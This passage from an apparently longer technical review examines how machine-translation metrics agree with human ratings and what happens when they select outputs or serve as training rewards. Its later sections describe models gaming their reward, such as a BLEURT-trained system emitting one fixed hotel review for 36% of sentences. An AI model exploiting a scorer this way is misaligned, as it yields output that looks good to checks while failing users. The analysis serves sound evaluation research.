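| Claude 4 | Language-model judge | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | Language-model judge | 0.811 | 0.819 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Word vectors, with reference | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Character sequences, with reference | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
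| MetricX-25 | Fitted to ratings | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET22 | Fitted to ratings, with reference | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi22 | Fitted to ratings, QE | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand | Reads only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

The strongest language models did best at ranking systems. At segment level, the top three groups contained only YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, all simple comparisons with a reference, and most of the judges did much worse. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis. They suggest several possible causes: the difficult source texts, the longer segments, the smaller number of segments and the wider range of languages.

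Ties probably explain part of it. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a source the same score, so it is right only when people also tied the two translations. Its accuracy of 0.193 suggests that people tied roughly 19% of the pairs. A scorer that guessed an order for every pair would get half of the remaining 81% right, or about 0.40. Claude 4 did worse than that, yet its averages ranked whole systems very well, so its individual scores must contain some information. It most likely gave both translations in many pairs the same round number. The accuracy statistic counts such a tie as an error whenever people saw any difference, but ties have little effect on an average over many segments. The organisers of the 2024 round had already suspected frequent ties when GEMBA-ESA, another judge, ranked lower against ESA ratings than against MQM ratings.

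By 2026 the best judges were ahead at both levels. *Hy-MT3* reprints official results for eight translation directions. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached a PDP of 0.736 for segments and an SPA of 0.924 for systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol was within a few thousandths of both. COMET22 reached 0.610 and 0.862, chrF 0.601 and 0.890, and CometKiwi22 only 0.426 and 0.724. It's unclear how much the judges improved at segment level, because the competition had switched to a statistic that penalizes scorers with coarse scales less. Raters had also begun to see competing translations together, which may well have made them more reliable at rating small differences.

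The Tencent team then ran TransRubric, its own judging method, on the same data and reported the highest segment-level result, 0.744, with an SPA of 0.920. In this test, TransRubric ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash without references. But to measure the progress of its translation models, the team ran TransRubric with two other judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and gave them references on most benchmarks. The WMT correlations were therefore measured on a different scorer from the one used to report the gains. Compared with plain Gemini, the rubric raised the segment-level result by only 0.008 and lowered the system-level result by 0.004, so most of the agreement seems to come from the model.

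### A correlation belongs to a sample of systems

COMET22 had the same weights in 2025 and 2026, but its SPA was 0.709 in one year and 0.862 in the other. The competition had changed its languages, translation systems, references, rating method and some details of the statistic. A single "correlation with human judgement" for COMET22 is therefore not very informative without details of the sample it came from.

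The mix of translation systems matters especially when some were tuned on metrics. Lavie and colleagues tested this by repeating the system-level analysis on systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. In the table above, COMET22 gains 0.06 from the change and MetricX-25 gains 0.045, while YiSi-1, chrF and GPT-4.1 hardly change. This is what the worked example predicts if tuning gives some systems a constant error on metrics like COMET and MetricX. Lavie and colleagues therefore warned developers against evaluating system variants with any metric used in training them.

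The tuned systems may differ from the others in many ways, including size and range of quality, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. But a general change in difficulty would probably have affected the string metrics too. CometKiwi22 gained only 0.025 and remained poor, so tuned systems cannot be its only problem.

The largest gain in the comparison was sentinel-cand's, from 0.572 to 0.684. Developers have little reason to tune a system on sentinel-cand, because it can't measure whether a translation matches its source. But it was trained on earlier WMT ratings, as COMET and MetricX were. The tuned systems seem to have acquired features of the target text, perhaps a style, that models trained on these ratings generally overrate. If so, the metrics share an error, and COMET would be a weak check on a system tuned on MetricX.

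Agreement also depends on the quality of the references. Human raters placed the reference translation above every system in some language pairs, and around the middle in others. System-level agreement was 0.16 lower for YiSi-1 in the pairs with poor references, 0.15 lower for chrF, and only 0.04 lower for COMET22. Several judges that used no reference did better in those pairs, by as much as 0.20, although the two groups of pairs also differed in language. The good result for string metrics in 2025 may therefore not hold where references are weaker.

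Finally, correlations fall when all the systems in a sample are good. In the worked example, if the standard deviation of the systems' average quality is halved to 0.1 and the metric's errors stay the same, the system-level correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.75, or from 0.68 to 0.45 with the constant error. If individual translations also vary half as much, the segment-level correlation falls from 0.45 to about 0.25. The metric is as precise as before, but there is less variation in quality for it to detect. A correlation from a sample of good and bad systems therefore overstates how well the metric can compare two versions of one strong system, which usually differ very little. *Hy-MT3* reports that strong models' scores on standard benchmarks have become so close that the models are hard to tell apart with neural metrics.

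### How large a score difference has to be

A developer may report that a new system leads the old one by 0.01 on COMET22. WMT publishes thresholds for interpreting such differences. Lavie and colleagues tested whether the human ratings of each pair of translation systems differed significantly. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference in human ratings for each difference in metric score, constrained so that the probability never falls as the metric difference grows. The threshold is the score difference at which the probability reaches 80%.

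They repeated the procedure with significance tests on the metric's own scores. These tests show only whether the metric would probably prefer the same system on another sample of text, and they require much smaller differences:

| Metric | Lead for 80% confidence in a significant human difference | Lead for 80% confidence in a significant metric difference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
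| COMET22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| CometKiwi22 | 0.048 | 0.0046 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 6.1 | 1.5 |

The lead of 0.01 on COMET22 would probably be statistically significant on the metric, but it is well below the 0.017 that predicts a significant difference in human ratings. For CometKiwi22, the thresholds for significance on the metric and in human ratings differ by a factor of ten.

The 2025 thresholds pool 14 language pairs, which hides large differences between pairs for some metrics. In 2024, with separate thresholds for each pair, BLEU needed a lead of 5.4 for English to German, 11 for English to Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese to Chinese. COMET-22's threshold varied less, from 0.017 to 0.021. The threshold also depends on how it is defined. Another conversion from 2024, by Tom Kocmi and coauthors, is based only on how often the metric picks the system with the higher human rating. By that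 standard, COMET-22 needs a lead of 0.0056 to be right 80% of the time.

All these thresholds were fitted to particular pairs of systems, and they don't hold when one of the two systems has been tuned on the metric. A system's lead on the metric is its lead in quality plus the difference between the metric's errors on the two systems. In a mixed sample, this difference in errors is partly random, and the fitted curve allows for its usual size. Tuning makes it larger and makes it favor the tuned system. Suppose a tuned system leads its predecessor by 0.020 on COMET22, and 0.015 of this comes from phrasing that COMET22 overrates. Only 0.005 comes from quality, far below the threshold, but a reader who looks up 0.020 will conclude that people would very likely see a significant improvement. A test of statistical significance would not reveal the error, because the overrated phrasing would raise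 the score just as reliably on a new test set.

Lavie and colleagues offer the thresholds mainly to give readers a feel for unfamiliar scales, and say that the thresholds don't replace significance tests or human evaluation.

### When a metric agrees with people as well as people do

Human raters disagree with one another, which limits the correlation any metric can show and is another reason segment-level results look so much weaker than system-level ones. In the worked example, if each human rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the measured segment-level correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.32, although the metric is no worse. At system level the human errors average out too, and the correlation only falls from 0.90 to 0.87.

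Because single ratings are noisy, some automatic scorers now match or beat individual raters. *Hy-MT3* compared TransRubric, with the DeepSeek and Qwen judges, to ten annotators who had studied English. The scorers and annotators all rated the same 651 Chinese–English translations, three for each source text. English translation experts then revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores was treated as correct. TransRubric picked the better translation in 59.9% of pairs, more often than seven of the ten annotators. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best reached 61.3%. The paper notes that the comparison may favour the annotators, since the correct answers were based on their scores.

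These accuracies are all fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing the order if there were no ties, so doing better than most of the annotators was not very hard. The result also reflects only how large the errors are, not what kind they are. Ten people's average is more accurate than a typical one of them because they make partly different mistakes, but averaging ten runs of one judge doesn't remove the scorer bias they all share. *Hy-MT3* calls TransRubric "far more consistent than human judgments" because its ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the ten people. But the first number measures how much one scorer varies between runs, and the second measures how much ten different people disagree. It would have been fairer to compare TransRubric with one person who rated the same translations ten times.

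Lavie and colleagues found failures that a human rater detected much more reliably than the metrics did. Some systems in 2025 wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. The automatic filter that helped choose systems for the human evaluation missed these failures. They then tested how well each scorer could identify translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They measured this by F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were bad with the share of bad translations that were flagged, using the best possible threshold for each scorer.

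For Serbian, the second human rater reached 86%, the best automatic scorer 74%, COMET22 42% and chrF 17%. For Egyptian Arabic, the second rater reached 98% and the best automatic scorers 84%. That 84% is less impressive given that sentinel-src, which is not given the translation, reached 76%. Failures were so common that flagging nearly everything worked quite well. For Icelandic, however, the best automatic scorer did better than the second rater, with 54% against 46%.

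A metric can therefore match a typical rater on ordinary translations and still miss a class of bad ones. This is a serious weakness when the metric is used to tune a system, because training can make a rare type of output common if the metric scores it too highly. A study's average agreement depends on how often each type of output occurs in its sample, and tuning changes those frequencies.

### Choosing systems and rewarding outputs

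System-level agreement is the relevant measure for a developer choosing between two finished systems. Independent errors average out over a few hundred segments, so even a metric with mediocre segment-level accuracy can be good enough. The correlation study should cover systems similar in quality and training to the two being compared. The WMT results come reasonably close to meeting this condition if no learned scorer was used in developing either system. They give much weaker support for comparing a tuned system with its untuned predecessor, because the metric's constant error differs between the two.

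Best-of-N and MBR decoding depend on segment-level agreement among translations of the same source text, which high system-level agreement doesn't guarantee. Claude 4 was among the best scorers at ranking systems in 2025, but it apparently produced so many ties that a decoder using it would often have had to choose between translations at random. Data filtering instead compares translations of different source texts, so a scorer that gives low scores to difficult texts will tend to remove them even when the translations are good.

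Reinforcement learning resembles both uses. GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, so the accuracy of each comparison depends on how good the scorer is at the segment level. Training then adds up a very large number of these comparisons, so errors that vary independently from one output to the next mostly cancel, as they do in a system average. They make training slower and noisier but don't push it in a particular direction. If the scorer consistently prefers some phrasing, however, the updates keep pushing the model toward that phrasing. A scorer with a segment-level correlation of only 0.45 and independent errors may therefore work better as a reward than one with a higher correlation whose errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

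## Experiments in which a metric chooses outputs or training data

An experiment can isolate a metric's effect on a single system, whereas a correlation study compares systems that differ in many ways. In one design, researchers use a metric to select among a translation model's candidate translations, then compare the selected translations with the model's ordinary output. The ordinary output usually comes from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step, or from beam search, which keeps several partial translations and looks for the most probable full translation. In another design, researchers train copies of one model on data selected by different metrics.

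### Selection that people confirmed

The first tests of MBR decoding with neural metrics were encouraging. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used a model to generate 1,000 candidate German translations of each English sentence. Professional translators then counted errors in the selected translations under MQM, where a lower score is better.

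| Output | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

Selecting with BLEURT reduced error points by 18%, a statistically significant improvement. Selecting with chrF or YiSi also raised the score on the metric used to select, but the translators found more errors in the selected outputs than in the beam search output.

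The gain was real, but BLEURT greatly exaggerated it. BLEURT scored the selected translations higher than a human translation that had less than a quarter of their error points. The selected translations' improvement over beam search was 185% as large as the human translation's when measured by BLEURT, but only about 22% as large when measured by MQM. The 185% figure is only a rough guide, because BLEURT compared the human translation with a single reference by another translator and may have underrated it.

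### The same metric with weaker candidates

Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a model of 93 million parameters instead of 375 million. Selection raised BLEURT from 69.7 to 70.5, but the average rating from professional translators, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, the average rating had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. Selecting outputs with a metric can therefore improve one system and harm another whose candidates are poor.

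Best-of-N selection with a QE metric did even worse. Choosing among the larger model's 1,000 candidates with the 2021 version of COMET-QE lowered the human rating from 4.47 to 3.44, and some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source sentence. MBR is less likely to choose such candidates because they don't resemble the rest of the pool. Using the 2020 version of COMET-QE as a held-out scorer would not have revealed the decline, since it also scored the chosen translations above beam search, but BLEURT scored them below it.

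Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, tested four ways of selecting translations. The first two were best-of-N with COMET-QE and MBR with COMET. The third used a weighted mix of four QE metrics and the model's own probability, with weights tuned to raise COMET. The fourth, a two-stage method, used this mix to draw up a shortlist and then chose from it by MBR with COMET. People rated the results from 1 to 5. The table gives changes from beam search for the three single-stage methods.

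| Test set | COMET-QE: COMET | COMET-QE: people | MBR: COMET | MBR: people | Mix: COMET | Mix: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, large model | +0.022 | −0.09 | +0.056 | −0.01 | +0.048 | +0.05 |
| English–Russian, large model | +0.085 | −0.37 | +0.088 | +0.04 | +0.108 | +0.03 |
| English–German, small model | +0.104 | −0.01 | +0.145 | +0.11 | +0.169 | +0.22 |
| English–French, small model | +0.074 | −0.29 | +0.132 | +0.13 | +0.158 | +0.13 |

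COMET rose in all twelve comparisons in the table, while the human ratings fell in five. Of the gains in human ratings, only the four of 0.11 or more were statistically significant. On all four test sets, the two-stage method produced the largest COMET gain, and people rated its output 0.02 to 0.17 points above beam search. For English to Russian, selection with COMET-QE and MBR with COMET produced almost the same COMET gain, but people rated the COMET-QE output much worse than beam search and the MBR output slightly better.

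Evaluation with MQM confirmed that using COMET-QE had harmed translations. It also showed that in one case, English to German with the large model, MBR with COMET increased the number of major errors from 139 to 161. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that a learned metric ranks systems less reliably once a developer has optimised for it, although the tuned mix was an exception. They still found that MBR, the mix and the two-stage method usually improved translations, especially those of the small models.

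### Wrong numbers and names

MBR decoding can also reveal which errors a metric penalises too little. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) generated 100 candidate translations per sentence between German and English. They selected translations with COMET and with chrF++, a variant of chrF, and read them side by side. Several of the translations selected with COMET had the wrong number or name, even though most candidates had it right. One gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band, and another misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene".

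They then checked every number in the test set. About 4.4% were wrong when BLEU chose the output and 4.6% when chrF++ did. The error rate was 7.2% with a version of COMET trained on direct assessment and 16.6% with a later version trained on MQM ratings, so better human ratings had evidently not removed this weakness.

To measure the weakness directly, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail in a correct human translation and recorded how far the COMET score fell. They scored each version against the same 100 candidates. Changing an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.232 on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing a number by 0.037. Replacing a single digit lowered it by only 0.024 in English and 0.011 in German. By comparison, the scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so a small difference in phrasing can easily outweigh COMET's penalty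 for a wrong digit.

This may be why an earlier WMT test had missed the problem. In that test, COMET mostly preferred a correct translation to one in which the numbers had been swapped, but real candidates differ in many ways at once. The weakness persisted when Amrhein and Sennrich compared candidates with human references instead of with one another. The average score drop from a damaged number rose to 0.068, but the drop from a damaged noun was still five times as large.

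Retraining COMET only partly helped. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with deliberately damaged numbers and names to the 640,000 original training examples, and lowered their ratings. The strongest version reduced the errors in MBR output, but beam search still made fewer. All the retrained versions kept nearly the same correlation with human ratings of systems, within 0.006 of the original on average, so an ordinary correlation study would not have revealed the weakness or the partial repair.

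### Nine metrics on the same outputs

Pombal and colleagues compared how selecting translations with each of several metrics affected scores on a wider set of metrics. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a language model specialised for translation, to generate 20 candidates for each sentence in the WMT23 test sets, in both directions between English and German and between English and Chinese. The table shows six of the nine evaluation metrics for English to Chinese. MetricX is the reference-based version, and lower MetricX scores are better.

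| Selection | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |
| MBR with BLEU | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 | 42.99 | 44.34 |

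Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points, while switching to a 70-billion-parameter version of the model without MBR raised it by only 0.10. A published conversion implies that people would prefer the MBR output more than 90% of the time, but it assumes that the metric was not also used to produce the output. MBR lowered chrF by 3.5 points and BLEU by 4.3.

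The evidence that COMET and BLEURT disagree is much weaker than the evidence that word overlap fell. BLEURT's drop from 72.89 to 72.55 almost disappeared when the pool grew to 50 candidates or when the 70-billion-parameter model generated the candidates. In the other three translation directions, MBR with COMET raised BLEURT. But chrF fell in all these tests.

In English to German translation, each metric rose more when it was the one used for selection. COMET rose by 1.31 points after selection with COMET and by 0.30 after selection with BLEURT. BLEURT rose by 2.39 after selection with BLEURT and by 0.99 after selection with COMET. Each comparison uses a single metric, so differences in scale can't explain the gap. Some of the extra gain may be real, because one metric may detect improvements that the other misses. The smaller gains could also include error, since the two metrics share training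 data and design.

In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern with a weaker model and 256 candidates. When they selected English–German translations with COMET, COMET rose by 8.0 points, CometKiwi by 4.9, BLEURT by 3.3 and chrF by 0.5, while BLEU fell by 0.5. They call this overfitting, but the gains on most other metrics are compatible with a real improvement that is smaller than the COMET gain suggests.

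They also varied how many candidates served as references for the others. With 4 references, the COMET gain was already 7.2 points. Using 256 reduces the noise in the average but not COMET's bias.

### Training data chosen by a metric

To test indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter model, separately on four sets of 80,000 translated sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose one set at random. For each of the other three, they took the pairs scored highest by one metric (CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, all in QE form). The three sets chosen by metric hardly overlapped. For English to Chinese, the trained models scored as follows.

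| Training data | CometKiwi | xCOMET (QE) | MetricX (QE, lower is better) | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 76.78 | 24.36 |
| Chosen by CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 79.28 | 26.57 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 77.51 | 26.13 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 78.74 | 24.04 |

Most metrics scored models trained on filtered data higher than models trained on random data. But CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX each gave the highest score to the model trained on data it had selected. The filtering probably helped, but we can't tell from these three metrics which filter was best.

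This self-preference mostly disappeared in the other translation directions. In German-to-English and Chinese-to-English translation, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection came first on all nine metrics, including xCOMET and MetricX. This agreement makes a metric's own bias a less likely explanation, although the seven neural metrics could still share an error.

For English to German, filtering with xCOMET appears to have harmed the model. It beat the random baseline by 1.8 points on the QE version of xCOMET but lost 11.1 points on chrF, 3.9 on COMET and 6.6 on CometKiwi. Its MetricX error score rose from 6.65 to 10.06. A team that used xCOMET for both filtering and evaluation would have reported an improvement.

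Filtering distorted the scores less consistently than MBR did, as Pombal and colleagues had expected. But the tables don't show how much the scores would vary if the same model were retrained, so small differences between filters mean little.

### Judges used to select

Pombal and colleagues also ran MBR with two language-model judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese-to-English translations. Selecting outputs with Prometheus raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting outputs with InstructScore raised the InstructScore result from −6.07 to −4.86 (0 means no errors) but lowered COMET to 81.00 and chrF to 47.24.

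Each judge also gave slightly higher scores to the translations selected with the other. Prometheus scores rose by 0.12 after selection with InstructScore, and InstructScore scores rose by 0.08 after selection with Prometheus. If a developer had selected with one judge and checked with the other, the check would have appeared to confirm an improvement, even though scores from the specialised translation metrics fell. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether the translations improved. Both judges are older and weaker than the language models that led the 2026 WMT comparison, so the effect may differ in size for current judges.

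### Where the extra score comes from

Pombal and colleagues looked at individual English–Chinese segments because an average can rise when every translation scores a little higher or when some score much higher. For a comparison free of interference, they switched from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model, using greedy decoding for both. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of the segments.

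They then compared the smaller model's greedy output with its output after MBR with COMET. The two metrics still agreed on about 63% of the segments. COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly 33%, and only about 4% showed any other result. The metrics didn't disagree much more often than before, but COMET was now the one that rose in nearly all the disagreements, and these segments account for the conflict between the two averages.

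A line fitted to the segments shows the same pattern, with COMET rising by nearly 2 points where chrF didn't change. MBR with BLEURT, which didn't use COMET for selection, also raised COMET relative to chrF, but by a smaller amount. COMET and BLEURT scores have a correlation of 0.75 across translations of the same source, so selecting for high BLEURT scores tends to select for high COMET scores too.

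A larger gain in COMET than in chrF doesn't by itself show that COMET is wrong. Selection with COMET would produce the same pattern if COMET measured quality perfectly and chrF were mostly noise. The comparison with human scores is therefore the most important part of the analysis.

Pombal and colleagues made that comparison with the English–Chinese systems and human ratings from WMT24. They compared the larger Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR, which had ranked first on automatic metrics in that year's competition, and GPT-4, which people rated highest in this language pair, with four systems that had not used COMET. At the same lead in human score, Tower-v2 tended to have a larger lead on COMET than GPT-4 did. This agrees with the system-level results of Fernandes and colleagues. Pombal and colleagues also used the finding to build a correction method, MINTADJUST.

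However, GPT-4 and Tower-v2 differ in much more than decoding, and Tower-v2's developers had also used metrics to filter its training data. The comparison supports the claim that COMET overrated Tower-v2, but it doesn't show that MBR caused all of the overrating. Freitag and colleagues ran a cleaner test by having humans evaluate one model's output with and without MBR. Pombal and colleagues had no human ratings for their own WMT23 outputs.

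### When people see no gain over greedy decoding

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used many metrics to select translations, scored each metric's selections with many metrics, and added human ratings. Neural metrics overrated translations selected with the same metric or a related one. In the human ratings, translations selected with a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding.

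The last result conflicts with the human ratings from 2021 and 2022. This may be because translation models had improved in the meantime, leaving less variation in quality for a metric to detect. *In the Blind* reports that three metrics agreed with human preferences on only 56% to 58% of pairs of translations from the 2025 WMT competition, where guessing would give 50%.

Selecting translations with a metric raised human ratings in an English–Japanese experiment. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* used the metric CometKiwi to choose among 1,024 candidates from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments for each size on a scale from 0 to 100. Average ratings rose from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest.

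The choice of baseline probably explains part of the difference from Kovacs and colleagues' results. The Qwen experiment compared each selected translation with one randomly sampled translation. Random sampling sometimes spoils a sentence by picking an improbable word, and greedy decoding avoids this. A selected translation can therefore be much better than a random sample without being better than the greedy translation that a user would otherwise receive.

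### Whether word-overlap metrics are right to fall

Many of these experiments treat a fall in BLEU or chrF as a warning, but the fall may not mean that the translations are worse. Beam search and greedy decoding favour common wording, which is also likely to appear in a reference, so choosing a good translation with less common wording lowers the overlap with the reference.

BLEU can score a human translation below a worse machine translation. Freitag and colleagues scored one human translation of a German test set against another and got a BLEU score of only about 31. Beam search output scored 34.3 against the same reference, although professional translators found five times as many error points in it as in the human translation. A system that improved from beam search toward human quality could therefore easily lose BLEU points.

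But the same study shows that a fall in BLEU is weak evidence of whether translations got better or worse. Selection with BLEURT lowered BLEU by similar amounts for both models, 8.9 points for the large one and 10.4 for the small one, yet human evaluation found that the large model's translations improved and the small model's got worse.

In the Qwen experiment, word overlap was a poor guide to translation quality for English to Japanese but a good one for English to Icelandic. For Japanese, people preferred translations chosen from a small model's 1,024 candidates to single translations from some larger models, but BLEU and chrF++ ranked the larger models higher. For Icelandic, BLEU and chrF++ fell for every model except the largest, while the neural metrics kept rising. The researchers inspected the output and found garbled text that switched into unrelated languages such as Chinese.

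Word-overlap metrics also penalise the wrong years and misspelled names in COMET's selections. The drop of 3.5 chrF points in Pombal and colleagues' English–Chinese test could therefore reflect both acceptable changes of wording and serious mistakes. To find out how much of each, someone has to read the source and judge whether the greedy translation or the selected one is better. Adding more automatic metrics doesn't settle the question if the neural metrics share errors and the string metrics all penalise unusual wording.

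### The limits of a fixed pool

MBR and best-of-N can only choose from translations the model generates. With 20 independent candidates, selection can make a particular output at most 20 times as likely as it is in a single draw. If COMET overrates a strange phrase that the model produces once in a million attempts, selection can raise the phrase's frequency to at most one in 50,000, or one in 1,000 with a pool of 1,000 candidates.

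Data filtering is limited in a different way. Keeping 80,000 of 10 million examples is severe selection, but the sentence pairs existed before anyone scored them, and no system had adjusted them to raise their scores. The model then trains on the selected pairs without receiving scores for its own output.

Neither design can therefore show what happens over a long training run in which the metric scores the model's own output at every update. Each update changes the candidates available for the next one, so an extremely rare phrase that keeps scoring high can become common, and the limit of 20 or 1,000 times its original frequency no longer applies.

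## Experiments in which a metric is the training reward

A metric used as the training reward may agree well with people about a system's original outputs but much less well about its outputs after thousands of updates. This change in how a metric relates to human judgement is called metric drift. Researchers can detect it by having people rate outputs from before, during and after training.

### BLEU and ROUGE as rewards

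The early experiments used word-matching metrics. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model that Google first trained to predict human translations word by word, then tuned with reinforcement learning to raise its BLEU score. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained three versions of a news summariser. The first learned only to predict the words of human summaries, the second learned only from a ROUGE-L reward, and the third learned from a weighted sum of both objectives.

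| System | Training | Score on the reward metric | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, English–French | Word prediction | BLEU 40.35 | 4.46 out of 6 |
| Google, English–French | Word prediction, then BLEU reward | BLEU 41.16 | 4.44 out of 6 |
| News summariser | Word prediction | ROUGE-L 35.49 | Readability 6.76, relevance 7.14 out of 10 |
| News summariser | ROUGE-L reward | ROUGE-L 39.08 | Readability 4.18, relevance 6.32 |
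| News summariser | Both objectives together | ROUGE-L 36.90 | Readability 7.04, relevance 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's neural system by 0.81 points, but people rated the system no better. The older phrase-based system in the same test had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87. Moving from that system to the neural one had raised the rating by about 0.18 points per BLEU point. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have raised it by about 0.14 points. The Google team suggested that 500 rated sentences were too few, that raters could not notice such a small change, or that BLEU did not match people's judgments of quality. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Google's researchers doubted the gain enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their tests on production data.

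The summarisation result is much clearer. For each of 100 articles, five crowd workers rated every summary without knowing which model had written it. The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE score and by far the worst readability. Its summary of a Formula One article scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the word-prediction model's, but it ended in fragments: "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." Because ROUGE counts shared words, short fragments barely lower the score. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, nearly every summary ran to the maximum length, and many broke off mid-sentence.

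People rated the model trained on both objectives highest for readability and relevance. Its ROUGE-L gain was 1.4 points, compared with 3.6 for the other tuned model, so a developer choosing between the two by ROUGE would have picked the one people rated lower. The word-prediction objective probably kept the sentences of the model trained on both objectives close to ordinary prose.

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both reward and evaluation metric probably amplifies ROUGE's flaws. In its human evaluation, summarisers trained with a learned metric in the reward showed a significant improvement in relevance.

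### Sentences that score well against any reference

A learned scorer can fail more dramatically than ROUGE. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, took ordinary translation models and tuned them on six metrics, one at a time. They used minimum risk training, in which the model lists 12 candidate translations ŷ of a source text x and training reduces the expected loss

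R(θ) = Σ P(ŷ | x; θ) Δ(ŷ, y).

Here y is the reference, and Δ is large when the metric's score is low. Reducing R moves probability toward the candidates that the metric scores highest, much as reinforcement learning does.

The table shows how training on four of the rewards changed the metric scores for English to German. UniTE is a learned scorer built on the same language model as COMET, and BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. This version of COMET can give negative scores, so a score can fall by more than 100%.

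| Reward | Change in the reward metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BLEURT | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | +15% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −80% | −574% |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19% | −32% | −0.4% | +3% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | +2% | +13% |

For 36% of the 3,003 test sentences, the model trained on BLEURT wrote one of two nearly identical German hotel reviews instead of a translation. Both were clumsily worded, praised the location and the helpful staff, and differed only by one capital letter. One version appeared 689 times and the other 386 times. BLEURT gave the more common version 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was "a". Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations. For German to English, training on BARTScore produced long strings of the word "Mallorca!"

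The hotel review seems to have come from the translation corpus, which contained many reviews like it. The model could therefore produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT overrated them enough for training to make them common. Yan and colleagues suspect that the flaw came partly from BLEURT's training data, because it was derived from translation corpora and included many artificial examples. A study of BLEURT's correlation with human ratings would probably not reveal the flaw, because no normal translation system translates an unrelated sentence as a hotel review.

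Training on BLEURT worked much better when the target language was English, where it also raised COMET and UniTE scores for all three source languages (German, Chinese and Finnish). Evidence that a scorer is safe to optimise in one language pair may therefore not apply to another.

Training on COMET did not cause collapse. It raised UniTE scores by about 10% and lowered BLEU scores by 15%. But Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained language model tended to rise and fall together during training, so the rise in UniTE is weak evidence that the translations had improved.

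### Human preference rises, then falls

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, varied the optimisation pressure and had people judge the results. Their team at OpenAI collected human comparisons between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and fitted a reward model r to them. For a post x, the fitting minimised the average of

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

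where people preferred summary y₁ to y₂ and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The team then trained a summariser by reinforcement learning on the reward

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the tuned and original models give to the summary. The second term penalises distance from the original model, so a smaller β allows more optimisation.

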